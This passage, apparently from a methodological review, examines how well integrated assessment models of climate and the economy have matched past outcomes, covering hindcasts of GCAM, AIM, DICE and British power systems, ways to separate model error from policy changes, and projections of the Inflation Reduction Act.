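Their intervals reflect only uncertainty about the productivity parameters, not future wars, slumps and inventions, so even a sound model's intervals would probably miss the outcome more than one time in twenty. Their test also measures coverage rather than skill, so a model can fail it and still predict better than a simple trend.

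More elaborate growth theory doesn't seem to improve forecasts. Millner and McDermott tried two of other economists' proposed replacements, in which productivity growth depends on what happens in the economy. Neither produced usable forecasts, because the equations were too loosely specified to estimate or the estimated versions became unstable. They say this is because economists built growth theory to explain why some countries grew faster than others. That work treats productivity as whatever capital and labour don't explain, but forecasting requires a reliable theory of how productivity itself will change, which nobody has.

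In *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* (2022), Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues built a world model similar to DICE, but added a population that responds to income and four energy technologies that replace one another. They treated every parameter as uncertain and used data for 1820–1899 to hindcast 1900–2019. The median run slightly underestimated economic growth after 2000 and missed the rapid rise in emissions that began around then, although it captured the more recent slowdown. The 90% intervals were much too wide after 1950 because errors had built up over the decades.

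In a second test, they held back 40 years of data at a time and refitted the model to the rest, repeating this fifty times. The 90% intervals now contained 92% of the held-back values for population and output, and 93% for emissions, which is close to the ideal 90%. But the task was easier because the model usually had data from after the missing years as well as before them, which makes this more like filling a gap than forecasting. A ministry making a forecast has only the earlier data.

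### Land and buildings in GCAM

In *A Hindcast Experiment Using the GCAM 3.0 Agriculture and Land-Use Module* (2017), Calvin, Wise and colleagues calibrated GCAM to data from before 1990 and ran it to 2010 with actual population and income. They compared the land area it allocated to nine crops with figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Snyder and colleagues later rescored the same runs because the original summary scores obscured too much detail.

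The errors were small for most crops when averaged over the world. But GCAM sets prices so that world supply equals world demand, and a good world total is partly a result of this rule, which many different maps of farmland can satisfy. If the model puts 10,000 km² too much wheat in one region and 10,000 km² too little in another, the average error is zero. Snyder and colleagues therefore also averaged the absolute errors, which gives 10,000 km² in this example, and this figure was larger than the ordinary average for every crop. For wheat, good results in Canada, the United States and eastern Europe made up for poor ones in India, Latin America, south-east Asia and Australia and New Zealand. Any IAM that balances world markets this way is likely to have the same problem.

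Splitting the error into bias and variability shows that bias was the main problem. In the best of the four runs, the RMSE for the United States exceeded the standard deviation of the observations for every crop except wheat. With the bias removed, it did so only for rice and root crops. The model drifted away from the observed trend, and in several regions it showed the farmland for a crop expanding when it was shrinking, or the reverse.

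The runs with real harvest data did worse than those that extended the yield trend of 1961–1990. Farmers in the model knew each year's harvest before they planted, so they planted less before a bumper crop and more before a drought. Calvin and colleagues found that basing planting on expected yields and production on actual ones fixed this. More accurate inputs can make a hindcast worse if they give people in the model knowledge that nobody had. Adding the extra demand for maize from American biofuel rules also changed the results, and the best run combined that demand with the yield trend.

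Farmland is a comparatively easy case because a planting decision lasts a year. Snyder and colleagues warn that errors may build up in parts of the model with long-lived equipment, such as power stations, which last thirty years or more.

Chaturvedi, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Model Evaluation and Hindcasting*, calibrated GCAM to 1990 and compared its results for American buildings with historical estimates for 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010, broken down by fuel, service and state. Heating was easier to model than cooling because most American homes were already warm enough in 1990, so demand for heat had little room to grow. Air conditioning was still spreading, and nobody knew where it would level off. The researchers conclude that long-term models will tend to underestimate services that grow quickly over a short period.

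Chaturvedi and colleagues also ran into a problem with the historical record. Utilities meter electricity and gas but not services such as cooling, so the historical figures for services come from other models. For services, then, the hindcast compares one model with another. They still call the long-term insights from such models "fairly robust" even where the models miss short-term changes, but a twenty-year test of one sector in one country can't establish that.

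### World energy use and British power stations

Fujimori, Dai and colleagues (2016) tested the Japanese model AIM more broadly in *Global energy model hindcasting*, simulating world energy use from 1981 to 2010. The results for world primary energy, coal, electricity and biomass were close to the statistics. Oil and natural gas fitted less well, possibly because the model had the wrong response to prices. The fit was also worse for individual regions, especially poor ones. An earlier version of the work, *Historical Energy Simulation* (2015), reports a gap of about 10% between simulated and actual total primary energy.

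World energy use grew by well over half in those thirty years, so an error of 10% is much smaller than the error from assuming no change. But the result is less impressive because the modellers supplied GDP, population and the rate of technical progress in energy use, which together account for much of the growth in demand. The model was also calibrated to 2005, which lies inside the test period, and the fit improves towards that year, as expected. A more demanding benchmark would use the same GDP figures and assume that energy use per dollar kept falling at a steady rate.

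In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Evelina Trutnevyte (2016) tested an assumption that many IAMs share rather than a particular IAM. By her count, half of the 30 IAMs behind the IPCC's fifth assessment calculate the cheapest energy system, and four-fifths of those do so with perfect knowledge of the future. She tested whether Britain's electricity system had followed the cheapest path between 1990 and 2014. She gave her model, D-EXPANSE, actual electricity demand and, as far as she could reconstruct them, actual fuel and construction costs. This removed most of the uncertainty about inputs, so she was mainly testing the assumption of least cost.

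She then calculated the cost of the real power system from the same cost data and compared it with the cost of the model's cheapest system. To see whether errors in the data could explain the gap, she repeated the calculation 500 times with varied costs and demand.

| Discount rate | Extra cost of real path by 2004 | Extra cost by 2014 | Range by 2014 with varied inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
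| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

Some gap in cost was inevitable, since the real path could hardly be cheaper over the whole period than the cheapest one available. A gap of 9–23% is modest enough to suggest that cost does matter to what gets built. But the model chose a different mix of power stations. In the 1990s British companies rushed to build gas plants. The model built fewer of them, and more coal and nuclear, because its inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000. Its inputs also included later demand, so it stopped adding capacity before the 2008 crisis reduced demand. Real investors did not have this information, and they had other motives too. The regulator wanted new companies in a market that coal dominated, and let regional suppliers pass the cost of gas power on to customers despite evidence that the new plants could be more expensive than those they replaced. After 2005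 Britain added renewables, which the model left out because Trutnevyte had included no climate policy.

Trutnevyte also generated 500 alternative systems that cost at most 23% more than the cheapest (17% at the higher discount rate). The capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts across these systems, so a small difference in total cost allows very different power systems. Readers can't see this variation if modellers report only an IAM's cheapest system. Trutnevyte finds that the real path falls within the range of the alternatives but differs from the optimum, and sensibly recommends that modellers publish such ranges. The coverage is less impressive than it sounds, however, because she set the 23% and 17% limits from the largest gaps between real and cheapest costs in the same British data, which guaranteed that the range would include the real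 cost.

Britain was also privatising its electricity industry in those years, which makes it an unusual case. *Multi-country evidence on societal factors to include in energy transition modelling* (Fisch-Romito et al., 2025) extended the approach to 31 European countries for 1990–2019 and added factors other than cost. Well-chosen factors improved the hindcast in most cases, by up to 27% for the capacity of individual technologies. Public acceptance, investment risk and the influence of existing infrastructure helped most. The 27% is a best case and measures improvement over an earlier version of the model, so it does not show whether the better version would predict more accurately than extrapolating a trend.

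### Why a good fit can mislead

Modellers who find a mismatch usually try to fix it. In a 2017 working paper, Wilson and colleagues describe hindcasts of American buildings, of European transport and of India's response to the oil price rises of 2003–2006. In all three, the modellers changed their assumptions afterwards to bring the results closer to the record. This is sensible, but the same years can then no longer provide an independent test, because a second comparison would measure how well the modellers adjusted the model. Climate Interactive's *Model Comparison*, which compares its En-ROADS simulator with data from 1990 onwards, gives model improvement as its purpose, so a close match there is not an independent test either. Choosing social factors by how much they improve a hindcast creates the same problem. A cleaner design would choose them using twenty countries and score them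 on the other eleven.

Adjusted models can also match the past for the wrong reasons. Suppose a country's emissions stayed flat for twenty years. A model with fast growth in energy demand and fast switching to clean fuels can reproduce that, and so can a model with little of either. Both get a perfect score, but they may predict quite different emissions under a carbon tax.

Overlapping windows make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Millner and McDermott's 30-year test has 81 starting years, but neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 years, and only three windows fit into 1900–2010 without overlapping. The good 50-year forecasts after the war are nearly a single observation. Similarly, Europe's 31 power systems amount to far fewer than 31 separate trials, because they faced much the same gas prices and many were subject to the same EU rules.

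Models overlap too, because teams borrow code, cost estimates and base-year data from one another. If n models have errors of equal size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.8, ten models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Sometimes the model and the test share a source. GCAM's standard set-up takes its crop yields from FAO projections, and the land-use hindcast used FAO data as its observations. Some of the FAO series for Korea and Japan had almost no variation around their trend, so Snyder and colleagues doubted that they reflected real fields.

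### Does failure in the past matter?

Many modellers object that even a well-run hindcast is weak evidence about the future. Wilson and colleagues argue that a good fit to the past can't show that an IAM will be reliable under conditions with no historical precedent. Climate policy may itself change how energy markets work and what people want. They add that many IAMs are designed to find the cheapest route to a target, not to imitate a world that takes more expensive ones. The objection is strong here because neither the GCAM land runs nor Trutnevyte's model included a carbon price. A good score in those tests would have been evidence of how well the models predict farmland and power stations under the policies of the time, and only indirect evidence of how well they predict the effects of a $100-per-tonne carbon tax.

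Millner and McDermott accept that a model's past success doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, but argue that failure is still informative. If a model's structure produced large errors when economists applied it to the last century, a government should expect similar kinds of errors when it applies the same structure to this century. A hindcast can provide this warning because it tests the model's equations. A common alternative, running the model thousands of times with different parameters, can't, because it only shows how much the results vary if the equations are right.

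With so few independent outcomes, a hindcast can show that a model is bad much more easily than it can show that one is good. If a model makes three independent forecasts with 95% intervals and all three outcomes fall inside, that is only weak evidence that the intervals are right, because intervals that really cover 60% of outcomes would contain all three more than a fifth of the time. If two of the three fall outside, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, since correct ones would miss at least two outcomes less than 1% of the time.

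But an error counts against a model only if wrong inputs didn't cause it, so it matters that Millner and McDermott used the real labour force and Trutnevyte used the real fuel prices. Policy is the input most likely to be wrong in an old emissions projection, and checking whether it caused the error means rerunning the model with the policies that governments actually adopted.

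## How can model error be separated from a change in policy?

An emissions projection can be wrong because the model's equations are wrong, because the government adopted a different policy from the one assumed, or because economic growth and fuel prices differed from the assumptions. Modellers can always blame a failed projection on policy and growth, and they will often be partly right. To determine how far they are right, we need to estimate how much of the error came from each cause.

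### Splitting a miss into its parts

Let F be the model, a the inputs that the modellers assumed, o the inputs that researchers later observed, and y the outturn. Then

y − F(a) = [F(o) − F(a)] + [y − F(o)]

Correcting the model's inputs changes its output by F(o) − F(a). The remaining error, y − F(o), comes from the model itself.

Suppose a model projected emissions of 80 million tonnes at a carbon price of $50 per tonne, but the government set a price of $10 and emissions came to 95 million tonnes. The model projects 90 million tonnes when it is rerun with the actual price and growth. Wrong inputs therefore account for 10 million of the 15 million tonnes between projected and actual emissions, and model error accounts for the other 5 million.

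Splitting those 10 million tonnes between policy and growth requires two more runs, each with only one input corrected. In this example, each dollar of carbon price lowers modelled emissions by 0.4%, and the economy grew more slowly than the modellers assumed.

| Model's emissions (million tonnes) | Growth as assumed | Growth as observed |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price of $50 | 80 | 75 |
| Carbon price of $10 | 96 | 90 |

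Correcting the price first raises emissions by 16 million tonnes, and correcting growth then lowers them by 6 million. In the opposite order, correcting growth lowers emissions by 5 million tonnes, and correcting the price then raises them by 15 million. The order matters because the price removes a percentage of emissions, and a smaller economy has fewer emissions to remove. A common solution is to average over all the orders, which here gives +15.5 million tonnes for policy and −5.5 million for growth. With fuel prices as a third input, this calculation needs eight model runs instead of four.

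The 5 million tonnes is the model's error at a carbon price of $10, but its projection assumed a price of $50. Howerton and Lessler (2025) stress this difference in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*. Their example is epidemic infections at different vaccination rates, but the same logic applies here. Two models can have equal errors under the conditions that occurred and very different errors under the conditions that the modellers assumed. If real emitters respond half as strongly as those in the model, emissions at $50 would have been about 87 million tonnes, 12 million above the model's 75 million. If the modelled response is right but the model underestimates energy demand, emissions would have been about 79 million tonnes, 4 million above. Either fault produces the same 5 million error at $10. Since most carbon prices so far have been low, this seriously limits what the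 existing record can show.

The parts can also cancel each other out. If emissions had come to 80 million tonnes, the projection would have looked perfect, even though the inputs were off by 10 million in one direction and the model by 10 million in the other. Howerton and Lessler therefore propose a "total error" that adds the parts regardless of sign, which would be 20 million tonnes here.

### The choice of model and the choice of policy

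Policy may explain less of the gap between projection and outcome than modellers suppose. *A multi-model analysis of long-term emissions and warming implications of current mitigation efforts* (Sognnaes, Gambhir and colleagues, 2021) ran seven IAMs with the same population and GDP and, as far as possible, the same technology costs and fuel prices. In one set of runs, countries kept to their current policies until 2030. In another, they also met their pledges under the Paris Agreement. After 2030, either emissions per dollar of GDP kept falling at the same rate, or carbon prices rose in line with income per head.

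| Policy until 2030 | Energy CO2 in 2030 (billion tonnes) | Energy CO2 in 2050 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 32–36 | 26–40 |
| Current policies and pledges | 30–34 | 23–38 |

Adding the pledges lowers the ends of the ranges by only 2 to 3 billion tonnes, while the 2050 ranges are about 15 billion tonnes wide. Some of that width comes from the two ways of extending policy after 2030. But Sognnaes and colleagues found that the choice of model affected emissions more than the extension method did, and that the extension method affected them more than the pledges did.

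Much of the disagreement was already in the baselines, because the models converted the same GDP into very different amounts of energy use. Baseline emissions in 2050 reached 47 billion tonnes in the GEMINI model but stayed below 30 billion in MUSE. In India, current policies hardly lowered emissions below the baseline and were enough to meet the country's pledge, so the baseline largely determined the result.

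Disagreement between models is not the same as error. Current policies and pledges are also fairly similar assumptions, and a $100 carbon price would presumably have changed emissions much more. Still, at most one of seven different answers to the same question can be exactly right, so a modeller who blames a miss entirely on policy should have to demonstrate it.

### Rerunning the old model

The obvious way to separate model error from a change in policy is to calculate F(o) by rerunning the old model. This requires the original code and input files, a computer that can still run them, and ideally somebody who remembers how the model works. Few teams in the 1990s are likely to have expected that anyone would want to rerun their models.

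The people who rerun a model also know what actually happened. Howerton and Lessler call for "honest" reruns, which use nothing the modellers learned after the original projection, but note that modellers may have an incentive to cheat. As a safeguard, they suggest building a simple approximation of the model before the outcome is known, so that its output can be estimated for any value of the input. An IAM team could do this by publishing its projected emissions for ten carbon prices and five growth rates instead of one of each.

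Someone also has to decide which assumptions count as inputs. If solar panels became cheaper than a model assumed, a researcher could use the real cost in the rerun and remove some of the model's error. But the modellers chose the assumed cost, and a ministry relying on the projection was relying on their judgement. Correcting more assumptions makes the model look better. Howerton and Lessler recommend setting out what counts as an input in an evaluation plan when the modellers design the scenarios.

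Old models often can't represent the policy that a government chose, so the rerun has to replace it with an equivalent carbon price. Sognnaes and colleagues tested this substitution by making models reach the same 2030 emissions with a carbon price alone as with the actual policies. With only the price, the models used much more carbon capture and storage, which traps CO2 from power stations and factories and buries it. A rerun like this can therefore get total emissions right with the wrong technologies.

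Some models assume that investors foresee the whole century. If a researcher enters a subsidy that a later government abolished, those investors will know about the abolition from the start, much as the farmers in GCAM knew their harvests before planting. A fairer rerun would assume that the subsidy lasts indefinitely and stop at the date when its abolition was announced. It would then continue under the new policy, with everything built by that date held fixed.

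When nobody can rerun the model, a researcher can evaluate the published run whose assumptions came closest to what happened. Howerton and Lessler tested this method on 50 simulated places with vaccination rates between 30% and 50%. Their imperfect models had made projections for each place at exactly 30% and 50%. Because they had also simulated the "true" epidemic, they knew each model's real error. Judging every place by the nearer projection gave biased estimates of that error, with more bias where actual vaccination was further from the assumed rate. They would use the method only if nothing else is possible.

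### Comparing ratios, as climate scientists do

Climate scientists face the same problem with old temperature projections, because warming depends on emissions, which a model of the atmosphere doesn't predict. RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, explains that even a model with perfect physics would have projected too much warming if its builders had assumed 450 parts per million of CO2 in 2020, as some did.

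Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, collected 17 temperature projections from 1970 onwards, including one that Nordhaus made in 1977. They began by comparing the projected warming with the warming measured since publication. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the record, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. They then corrected for wrong inputs without rerunning anything, by dividing warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences:

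implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The constant 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of CO2. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. Critics have often cited it as a failure because its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than in reality, mostly because the team expected more methane and more of the gases used in refrigeration. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the projected warming per unit of forcing was roughly 20% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

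Hausfather and colleagues also calculated skill scores against a no-change benchmark, and the mean was 0.69 both before and after correcting for forcing. Hansen's middle scenario rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but a 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe fell from 0.84 to 0.51. Several models of that period warmed too easily because they ignored the time it takes to heat the oceans, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, and before the correction these two errors cancelled. Uncertainty in estimates of past forcing may also have made the test easier to pass, which could explain part of the rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections.

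Ratios fail when the response isn't proportional to the input. In the lowest of Hansen's three scenarios, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but the oceans keep warming for years afterward. The ratio therefore overstates the response, and the scenario's skill score fell from 0.66 to 0.28.

For an IAM, the corresponding ratio is carbon tax efficacy, and proportionality is a worse assumption there. On the DICE cost curve for 2050, a price of $10 cuts emissions by about 8.5%, or 0.85% per dollar, while $50 cuts them by 23%, or 0.47% per dollar. If DICE were perfectly accurate, a researcher who compared its ratio at $50 with the real ratio at $10 would conclude that it underestimated the response by nearly half. The comparison is fair only at similar prices. (Tol's tests of this ratio come later.)

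### Estimating what would have happened

A researcher can also use data to estimate emissions under a policy that nobody adopted, usually by comparing places with different policies. Howerton and Lessler generally prefer this approach. They fit a statistical relationship between vaccination and infections across the places in their simulation, use it to estimate infections at the vaccination rates the projections assumed, and compare the projections with those estimates. This approach doesn't require rerunning any model. Any bias in the estimates also shifts every model's measured error by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between models.

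The method depends on knowing how the places differ in other ways. Without information on how easily the disease spread in each place, the estimated errors were far too widely scattered. Even with that information, the method reproduced the true distribution of errors in only 10 of 20 comparisons. An alternative method, which reran each model and fitted its errors across the places, did so in 14. These results come from a simulation with perfect data and models of roughly the right form, so real policy evaluations will probably do worse.

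The effects of climate policy are especially hard to estimate statistically. Governments don't choose carbon prices at random, and a high price is easier to introduce where hydroelectric or nuclear power already supplies most of the electricity. One country's policy can also affect others. Subsidies for solar panels, for example, make panels cheaper everywhere, so countries without the subsidies are not an untreated comparison group. And because few high carbon prices are on record, a statistical estimate of the effect of a high price is also an extrapolation.

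### Modelling policy itself

A model could try to predict policy as well, instead of relying on assumptions that may be wrong. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) presents a small model that does so. It represents climate policy as a single effective carbon price, which rises or falls with the shares of the public that support and oppose climate policy. A "status quo bias" sets how large a majority is needed before policy changes. Opinion depends on what other people think, whether people notice unusual weather, and the laws already in force. Past policy also makes clean technology cheaper.

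Moore and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times with different parameter values and sorted the results into five groups, whose average warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.8 °C to 3.6 °C. In the largest group, which contained 48% of the runs, emissions peaked in the 2030s and warming reached 2.3 °C.

These percentages depend on parameters that the data barely constrain. The team compared the model with opinion surveys and average carbon prices in nine rich countries for 2013–2020, and with estimates of how Sweden's carbon price had affected emissions. The surveys gave some information about how slowly opinion changes. The policy parameters, which matter most here, remained largely undetermined, apart from some sign of status quo bias. For many other parameters, the team drew values evenly from a plausible range.

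Moore and colleagues see a "perhaps remarkable similarity" between their largest group and the projections of Sognnaes and colleagues, even though they did not give their model current policies as an input. The two match well for 2050, at 30 billion tonnes of fossil CO2, but for 2030 the Moore figure of 38 billion is above the top of the Sognnaes range. Agreement between two sets of projections also cannot replace a comparison with actual emissions.

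When a model predicts policy itself, the policy error moves from F(o) − F(a) into y − F(o), so a wrong carbon price counts as model error. That is right for a forecast but less useful to a ministry that wants to know what its own tax will do, because an error in emissions could come from the model's politics or its economics. To separate the two, a researcher would have to fix the carbon price at its observed value and rerun the model, which brings back the problems of rerunning.

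### Projections that change the policy they assume

Suppose a model projects that emissions will end up 20% above a country's target under current policy. In response, the government raises its carbon tax and meets the target. The projection was 20% too high because the government acted on it. A projection can also help make its own assumptions come true, when favourable results help a bill to pass and the policy assumed in the model run becomes law.

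Neither case invalidates a conditional test. The change in policy changes the model's inputs, and a rerun with the higher tax still tests how the model's economy responds. But if alarming projections lead governments to change policy, the assumptions behind those projections will seldom come true, so researchers will seldom be able to test them directly.

The effects of expectations are harder to separate from model error. An electricity company that believes a projection of high carbon prices may build wind farms early, and those wind farms will remain even if the government later sets a low price. If a researcher reruns the model with the low price, the results would not include those wind farms, and the researcher would wrongly record the difference as model error.

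### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was the most prominent climate law the United States had passed. It relied mainly on subsidies rather than a carbon price, and created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). *Emissions and energy impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023) compared the law's projected effects in nine models. Six covered the whole US energy system, much as process-based IAMs do for the world, and three covered only electricity. Some of these models had informed the debate in Congress before the law passed, so their projections were part of the policy record they would later be tested against.

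| Average of the models, with range | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas cut by 2030, from 2005 | 28% (25–31%) | 37% (33–40%) |
| Electric share of new car sales in 2030 | 31% (22–43%) | 41% (32–52%) |
| Wind and solar added per year, 2021–2035 | 27 GW | 58 GW (10–99 GW) |

Bistline and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as predictions. The models left out parts of the law and only partly represented obstacles such as planning permission, supply chains and grid construction.

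In July 2025 Congress cut back the credits. EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies some IRA energy credits, repeals others* (2025) reports that subsidies for electric cars ended on 30 September 2025. To qualify, new wind and solar projects had to begin construction before 5 July 2026 or start operating before 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service, projects begun before 2025 keep the older credits, and other zero-emission plants, such as nuclear plants, can get the full credit if construction begins before 2033.

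Neither column of the table now describes American policy. If emissions in 2030 are 32% below 2005 levels, they will fall in the narrow gap between the two ranges, and nobody will be able to tell from the published numbers whether the models were accurate. To score the models, modelers will have to rerun them with credits that apply for three years and then shrink on the dates in the new law.

The data for 2023 are easier to use, because the law was in force as the modellers had assumed. Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment in 2023* (2024) compares that year with the research firm's own projections and those of two other groups, Energy Innovation and the REPEAT Project at Princeton. It reports that electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, took 9.2% of new car sales, near the top of the projected range of 8.1–9.4%. Over this single year, however, the models did no better than a straight-line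 extrapolation. The share had risen from 4.4% in 2021 to 6.8% in 2022, and adding the same 2.4 points again gives exactly 9.2%.

The projections for electricity were less accurate. Developers added a record 32.3 GW of clean generation and storage in 2023, but the three groups had projected an average of 46–79 GW a year for 2023 and 2024. Assuming no change from the 24.5 GW added in 2022 would have come closer for 2023. To bring the two-year average up to even the bottom of the projected range, developers would have had to add 60 GW in 2024, and Rhodium Group expected considerably less.

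The models assumed the policy that was in force, so a change in policy can't explain this shortfall. Rhodium Group mainly blames slow permits, queues for grid connections and supply problems, which would make the shortfall model error. But costs, which are inputs to the models, had also risen in 2022 and 2023. The comparison also omits Rhodium's least favourable run, in which fast growth, cheap fossil fuels and expensive clean technology limit the 2030 emissions cut to 29% under the same law. Its other two runs gave 37% and 42%. Growth and prices therefore moved the result by 13 percentage points, more than the law's average effect of 9 points in the six whole-economy models. Nobody can say how much of the missing capacity was due to model error without rerunning the models with 2023 costs and interest rates.

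Comparing investment before and after the law doesn't isolate the law's effect. Businesses and consumers invested $493 billion in clean technology in the two years from mid-2022, 71% more than in the previous two years, according to the *Clean Investment Monitor*, a database run by Rhodium Group and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the electric share of car sales had already tripled between 2020 and 2022, so some of that growth would have happened anyway. The Breakthrough Institute's *Will The Inflation Reduction Act Beat Business as Usual?* compares the early projections with the historical pace of decarbonisation. This is a better benchmark, though it still assumes that the historical trend would have continued without the law.

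From the middle of 2025, people were reacting to the end of the credits as well as to the credits. Buyers of new electric cars had received an average of $6,709 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, and many evidently hurried to buy before the credits ended. The Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2025 Update* shows that clean investment reached a record $75 billion in the third quarter, largely because of electric car sales. Investment then had its largest quarterly fall in nearly a decade, according to Semafor's *EV sales drop caused decline in US clean investments, report finds*. Neither quarter is a fair test of a model in which buyers respond only to the current year's price. Averaging the two removes some of the distortion.

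Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor US Q2 2026 Update* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, spending on electric cars was only 3% lower than a year earlier. This small drop would show that the credit had very little effect only if everything else about the car market had stayed the same over that year. Spending is also a different measure from the sales shares that the models projected.

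Investment in large clean power projects rose by 29% over the four quarters to March 2026, to $105 billion, according to the Clean Investment Monitor. It more likely rose because developers were rushing to meet the deadline for starting construction than because cutting subsidies increases investment, as a naive comparison would suggest. *Navigating the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a guide to the new rules by the law firm K&L Gates, reported that developers were expected to race to start in time. If so, investment should then slump, and a fair test would use the total capacity built by about 2028 rather than the additions in any one year.

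Projections of the credits' cost are now nearly impossible to check against outcomes. Bistline and colleagues report projections of $330–870 billion through 2030, but different rules now apply for most of that period. Official estimates are also uncertain. In May 2023 Congress's tax economists estimated that abolishing the clean electricity investment credit would save $90.5 billion between 2026 and 2033. In July 2025 they estimated that restricting it would save $136.7 billion. Restricting a credit can't save more than abolishing it, so the difference must come from changes in the economists' methods, data or assumptions, as the Congressional Research Service acknowledges.

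Other projections will have the same problem. *High-ambition climate action in all sectors can achieve a 65% greenhouse gas emissions reduction in the United States by 2035* uses an IAM to project a 44% cut by 2035 under existing policies, including the Inflation Reduction Act. One baseline in *A Multi-Model Assessment of the Air Quality and Health Impacts of U.S. Energy Decarbonization* keeps the main electricity credits until 2035. The policy these projections assume ended early, so anyone who wants to score them in 2035 will need the models and their input files.

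## Have projected growth and emissions matched what happened?

Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, reran the first DICE model, from 1992, and compared its projections for 2015 with what happened. Modellers can seldom rerun a model that old, but the code still worked 25 years later. The 1992 version used data from the mid-1980s, so these were forecasts about thirty years ahead. The actual figures for 2015 come from the 2016 version of DICE, which includes them as historical data.

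### DICE's projections for 2015

| World in 2015 | Projection from 1992 | Outturn | Error relative to outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 6.87 | 7.40 | 7% too low |
| Output per person (2010 dollars) | 11,293 | 14,183 | 20% too low |
| Total output (trillions of 2010 dollars) | 77.6 | 105.0 | 26% too low |
| Industrial CO2 emissions (billion tonnes) | 42.3 | 35.7 | 18% too high |
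| CO2 in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 400 | Almost none |
| Forcing other than CO2 (watts per square metre) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 78% too high |
| Total forcing (watts per square metre) | 3.04 | 2.46 | 24% too high |
| Warming (°C) | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.31 °C too high |

The projection underestimated population and output and overestimated CO2 emissions, but its figure for the concentration of CO2 in the air was almost exactly right. Its largest error was in forcing from sources other than CO2, mainly because of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that also trap heat. The baseline wrongly assumed that policy would not stop the growth in CFCs, because in 1992 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out, had not yet proved effective.

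The model's concentration could be right even though its yearly emissions were wrong, because the concentration reflects all the CO2 that people have emitted over time and nature has not yet absorbed. Suppose the model's excess emissions grew steadily from zero in 1985 to 6.6 billion tonnes in 2015, totalling about 100 billion tonnes. *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026), a commentary on the latest Global Carbon Budget, puts the share of emitted carbon that stays in the air at about 48%. Since 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2 add one part per million, the excess would raise the concentration by only 6 parts per million, or 1.5%.

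Nordhaus found much the same when he replaced parts of the 1992 model with their 2016 counterparts, one at a time. Correcting the starting emissions and concentrations lowered the model's 2015 emissions by 23% but its 2015 concentration by only 2%. No other replacement changed the 2015 concentration by more than 2%, and the increases and decreases cancelled out. By contrast, his figures show that the IPCC's 1990 projection of 2015 emissions was only about 3% too high, while its projected concentration was 412 parts per million against an actual 401. A correct concentration after thirty years is therefore weak evidence that a model's emissions are right.

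The size of DICE's warming error depends on the comparison. The table shows a gap of 0.31 °C, but when Nordhaus compares DICE with the IPCC's 1990 projection, he puts DICE's error at only 0.06 °C. He does not reconcile the two figures. The smaller one refers to the projected "increase", which probably means warming since a recent year, not since the start of industrialisation. The observed warming of 0.85 °C in 2015 also looks out of date, since it fits poorly with the newer estimate that 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C warmer than 1850–1900. A higher observed figure would make the projection of 1.16 °C look more accurate, but that accuracy would be partly luck because the projected total forcing was 24% too high.

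### A change of units that looks like growth

Output was 35% higher than the 1992 model projected, but Nordhaus attributes most of the gap to a change in how output is defined rather than to errors in forecasting growth. The early model added up countries' output at market exchange rates, as most models did until about 2000, while the 2016 version uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which gives poor countries more weight. He converted the old dollars with a price index suited to PPP, but the old starting level still undercounted output in poor countries.

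The same change of units also distorts the comparison of emissions per dollar. Dividing emissions by output in the table gives 0.55 tonnes of CO2 per thousand dollars in the projection and 0.34 in reality, so the projected ratio was 60% too high. (Nordhaus lists ratios of 0.61 and 0.35, which make the error somewhat larger but do not quite match his own figures for emissions and output.) If the change of units explained the whole output gap, the error in emissions per dollar would shrink to 18%, the same as the error in emissions. The model's apparent underestimates of growth and decarbonisation are thus largely the result of a single measurement error. The errors in population and total emissions are more reliable findings because they do not depend on how output is measured.

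### Revised projections for 2100

The changes to DICE's projections for 2100 are larger, but they are not forecast errors, since nobody knows what will happen in 2100. Nordhaus splits the eventual error of a 1992 projection into two parts:

outturn in 2100 − 1992 projection = (outturn in 2100 − 2017 projection) + (2017 projection − 1992 projection)

Only the second part is known today. It shows how much the modeller has revised his projection, and the newer projection could still turn out to be less accurate than the older one.

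| World in 2100, without new climate policy | 1992 version | 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| Output (trillions of 2010 dollars) | 218.5 | 816.3 |
| Industrial CO2 emissions (billion tonnes) | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Warming (°C) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Climate damage (share of output) | 1.5% | 4.3% |

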